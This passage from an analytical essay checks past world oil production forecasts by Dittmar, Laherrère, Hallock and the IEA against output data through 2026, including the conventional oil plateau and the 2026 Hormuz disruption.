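The IEA's longer-range forecasts were also inaccurate. According to Dittmar, the agency forecast 115 mb/d for all liquids in 2020 in its 2001 outlook, 106 mb/d in 2006 and 96 mb/d in 2015. Demand in 2019 was 97.9 mb/d, so the first two forecasts were too high and the third was slightly too low.

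### Has the 2018 record fallen?

World output of crude and condensate reached a record in November 2018 that stood for about seven years. During that time, it was reasonable to suspect that the peak had passed. The date matched the best case in *Giant Oilfields and Future Production* (Robelius, 2007), which used the output of the largest fields to forecast a world peak between 2008 and 2018.

World oil production has now passed its November 2018 record. Ovi reports 86.7 mb/d for February 2026, more than 2 mb/d higher. Output outside the United States also reached a new high, of 73.0 mb/d, so American tight oil doesn't explain all of the increase. The best evidence for a full year is in Rigzone's *Who Is the World's Biggest Oil Producer?* (2026), which puts US output in 2025 at 13.6 mb/d, or 15.8% of the world's crude and condensate. That implies a world total of about 86 mb/d.

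Output of all liquids has grown even more, from Dittmar's figure of 93 mb/d for 2014 to the IEA's figure of 106.2 mb/d for 2025. Part of the increase may come from revised statistics, but other sources support most of it. The Institute for Energy Research reports that output of crude and NGLs grew by 0.9% a year from 2014 to 2024, reaching 96.9 mb/d, and Dalrymple (2026) reports growth of about 3.5% in 2025. Together these give an increase of almost 12 mb/d since 2014.

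### The conventional plateau since 2005

Nobody seems to publish a current figure for conventional oil as Dittmar defines it, but a rough estimate is possible. Of the 86 mb/d of crude and condensate produced in 2025, about 9 was US tight oil. Canada produced 2.6 mb/d from oil sands and tight oil in 2014, and its total output has since risen by about 1.4 mb/d. If all of that growth came from the same two sources, Canada's output from them is now about 4 mb/d, which leaves roughly 73 mb/d of conventional oil worldwide.

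| | 2005 | 2010 | 2014 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional oil (mb/d) | 72.2 | 72.4 | 71 | about 73 |

The estimate could be off by 1 or 2 mb/d, so it can't show whether conventional output has grown slightly or whether Laherrère and colleagues were right in 2022 to put the conventional peak in 2019. But it supports the claim of a plateau, which has now lasted twenty years.

Deepwater oil is a large part of the reason. Brazil's output rose from 2.3 mb/d in 2014 to 4.1 in February 2026, and most of it comes from deep offshore fields. By the narrower definition that Campbell preferred, output fell from 67 mb/d in 2005 to about 63 in 2012, so there was no plateau even in the early years. That decline of 0.9% a year was still much slower than he and Laherrère had predicted.

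The cause of the plateau is harder to determine and may have changed over time. Bentley, Mushalik and Wang called it "resource-limited" in the title of a 2020 paper listed by the Petroleum Analysis Centre, a group that studies oil depletion. That description fits the years from 2011 to 2014, when prices were high but conventional output did not grow. It fits the years since 2015 less well, because tight oil met much of the growth in demand, prices were mostly lower, and OPEC and its partners held back oil they could have sold.

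The length of the plateau makes the lowest URR estimates less plausible. The world had produced about 1,000 Gb by 2005, mostly conventional oil, and twenty more years at 72 mb/d add about 525 Gb. If Campbell and Laherrère's 1998 URR estimate of 1,800 Gb were right, 85% of the oil would be gone, yet output has not fallen. The remaining 275 Gb would last about ten years at that rate, so the estimate can still be right only if output soon collapses.

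### The 2015 forecasts after ten years

The forecasts that Dittmar, Laherrère and the IEA made in 2015 can now be compared with ten years of data. The 2025 figures below for Dittmar and Laherrère are halfway between their published figures for 2020 and 2030.

| | Conventional oil, 2025 | All liquids, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dittmar | 58 | 86 |
| Laherrère | 68.5 | 91 |
| IEA | about 71 | – |
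| Actual output | about 73 | 106 |

(All figures are in mb/d.)

The IEA came closest on conventional oil. Laherrère was about 4 mb/d too low, which is decent for a forecast that far ahead, but he was 15 mb/d too low on all liquids because he expected much less tight oil and other liquids than were produced. Dittmar was 15 mb/d too low on conventional oil and 20 mb/d too low on all liquids, so three-quarters of his all-liquids error came from conventional oil. He presented his figures as the most the world could produce, so recessions and quotas can't explain why actual production was higher.

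His forecasts for single countries show where the 3% and 6% rule of decline broke down:

| Country | Dittmar's forecast for 2020 | Dittmar's forecast for 2030 | Output in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angola | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Mexico | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Russia | 9.1 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| China | 3.6 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Norway | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Brazil | 1.8 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

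(All figures are in mb/d.)

Only Angola has declined about as fast as he expected. Mexico, which he used to develop the rule, still produced slightly more in 2026 than he had forecast for 2020. Norway now produces more than it did in 2014.

Dittmar had first tested his rule by applying it to output from 2000 to 2005. This gave 69 mb/d of conventional oil for 2014, only 2 mb/d below the actual figure. But for regions where output was still growing, he had to decide in hindsight when a forecaster in 2006 would have expected growth to end. He admitted such choices were "not free from wishful biases". The real forecast, made without knowing the answer, did far worse than the test had suggested.

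Hallock and colleagues' model also went badly wrong over the thirteen years after 2012, having matched the previous eleven almost perfectly. After checking it against those eleven years, they adjusted the settings for each country to match its past output and extended the runs. Under the broader definition, conventional output would fall by 11 mb/d by 2020 and by 27 mb/d by 2030. Starting from about 70 mb/d in 2012, that gives roughly 51 mb/d in 2025, some 20 mb/d below the estimate above. Campbell and Laherrère's decline of 2–3% a year, continued to 2025, gives an even lower 39 to 47 mb/d.

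Some forecasts for 2030 could still come true, though this is unlikely. *The peak of the oil age*, a resource-based study from 2010 of the IEA's 2008 outlook, put the total supply of crude, unconventional oil and NGLs in 2030 at 75 mb/d, 26 mb/d below the IEA's figure. Output would have to fall by about 6% a year from today's level to reach 75 mb/d. The IEA expects a fall of 8% a year if companies stop investing altogether, so a 6% fall would require them to stop nearly all investment. The German consultancy LBST forecast 39 mb/d, which would now require a catastrophe.

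### Pandemic, quotas and war

How accurate the forecasts look also depends on the year of the comparison. In 2020 the pandemic cut demand, and output fell with it. Outside the three largest producers (the United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia), output dropped to 42.8 mb/d in September 2020, but it was back up to 52.3 mb/d by February 2026. A comparison made in 2020 would have credited the pessimistic forecasts for a decline caused by the pandemic.

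Quotas affect output more slowly. In 2025 OPEC and its partners began to undo voluntary cuts, as the IEA reported that June. Crude output in the Persian Gulf rose by 1.3 mb/d, or 5%, in the year to November 2025, according to YCharts' *Persian Gulf Nations Crude Oil Production* (2026). The Gulf governments had been holding back at least that much, so output in the preceding years understated what the world could produce.

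Sanctions on Iran, Venezuela and Russia have also kept oil off the market, as have Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil facilities. The production data have also become less reliable. For April 2026, the IEA put Russian crude output at 8.83 mb/d and OPEC put it at 9.02 mb/d, and Ovi suspects that the true figure is a state secret.

The largest disturbance came in 2026, when war closed most of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for the Gulf's exports. Crude and condensate output reached a record in February, but soon afterward fell by about 10 mb/d in a single month, according to the EIA-based projection in Ovi (2026). Output fell again in April (Ovi, 2026, *April World Oil Production Drops Again*).

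The recovery shows that depletion had little to do with the drop in supply. Xinhua, citing the IEA, reports that world supply rose by 5.3 mb/d between August and October, and exhausted fields don't recover in two months. Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) adds that exports recovered even though attacks on shipping continued. The projection in Ovi's article puts crude and condensate production at 87.8 mb/d in December 2027, another record.

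Demand is recovering more slowly. It was 5 mb/d lower than a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.8 mb/d lower in the third, and the IEA expects it to be 2.7 mb/d lower in the fourth. The agency lists high prices, electric vehicles and better fuel efficiency among the reasons. If some of that demand never returns, 2025 or 2027 could be the peak year for all liquids. A forecaster who had predicted a peak in that year because of limited resources would then have the right date, even though weak demand caused the peak.

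The years 2019 and 2025 are probably the fairest for scoring the forecasts, since neither had a shock on this scale. But leaving out the years with shocks favours economic forecasts. They are meant to predict how much oil people will actually produce and use, and anyone who relied on them in 2020 or 2026 was badly misled, even if nobody could have foreseen the shock.

### Did either beat a simple trend?

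A forecasting method is worth using only if it is more accurate than extending the past trend in a straight line. Nobody seems to have published a proper test of this for world oil. Hallock and colleagues looked for other studies that had compared similar forecasts of conventional oil with later output, and found none.

The figures already given allow a rough comparison of the forecasts with a simple trend. Between 1973 and 2001, world crude output grew by about 0.7% a year. Extending that trend from the 2001 level of 80 mb/d for all liquids gives 88 mb/d for 2014, which is 5 mb/d too low. The IEA's 2001 forecast was 12 mb/d too high, and ASPO's was 18 mb/d too low. For conventional oil, the same trend gives about 75 mb/d, which is 4 mb/d too high but closer than any of the four forecasts from 2001 and 2006.

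A forecast that extends past growth depends on which years it uses. Oil output grew by almost 2% a year in the late 1990s, and continuing at that rate would have given about 102 million barrels a day for 2014, nearly as high as the IEA's forecast of 105 million. A fair test would fix the rule for choosing those years in advance and repeat the forecast from many starting years.

The more recent figures support the same conclusion, however. From 2005 to 2014, output of all liquids grew by about 0.9 mb/d a year. Extending that trend to 2025 gives 103 mb/d, which is 3 mb/d too low, while Laherrère's forecast was off by 15 mb/d and Dittmar's by 20 mb/d. The IEA's average error of 4% over five years is small partly because world output changes slowly. A forecast of no growth would have been 3% too low between 2005 and 2010 and 5% too low between 2010 and 2014.

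Hubbert's method is meant to predict turning points, which extrapolating a trend can't do. Western Europe produced about 6.4 mb/d of crude in the years around 2001 but 2.9 mb/d in 2014, so a forecast of constant production would have been more than twice actual output. The IEA's 2001 forecast predicted much of that fall, and ASPO's predicted nearly all of it.
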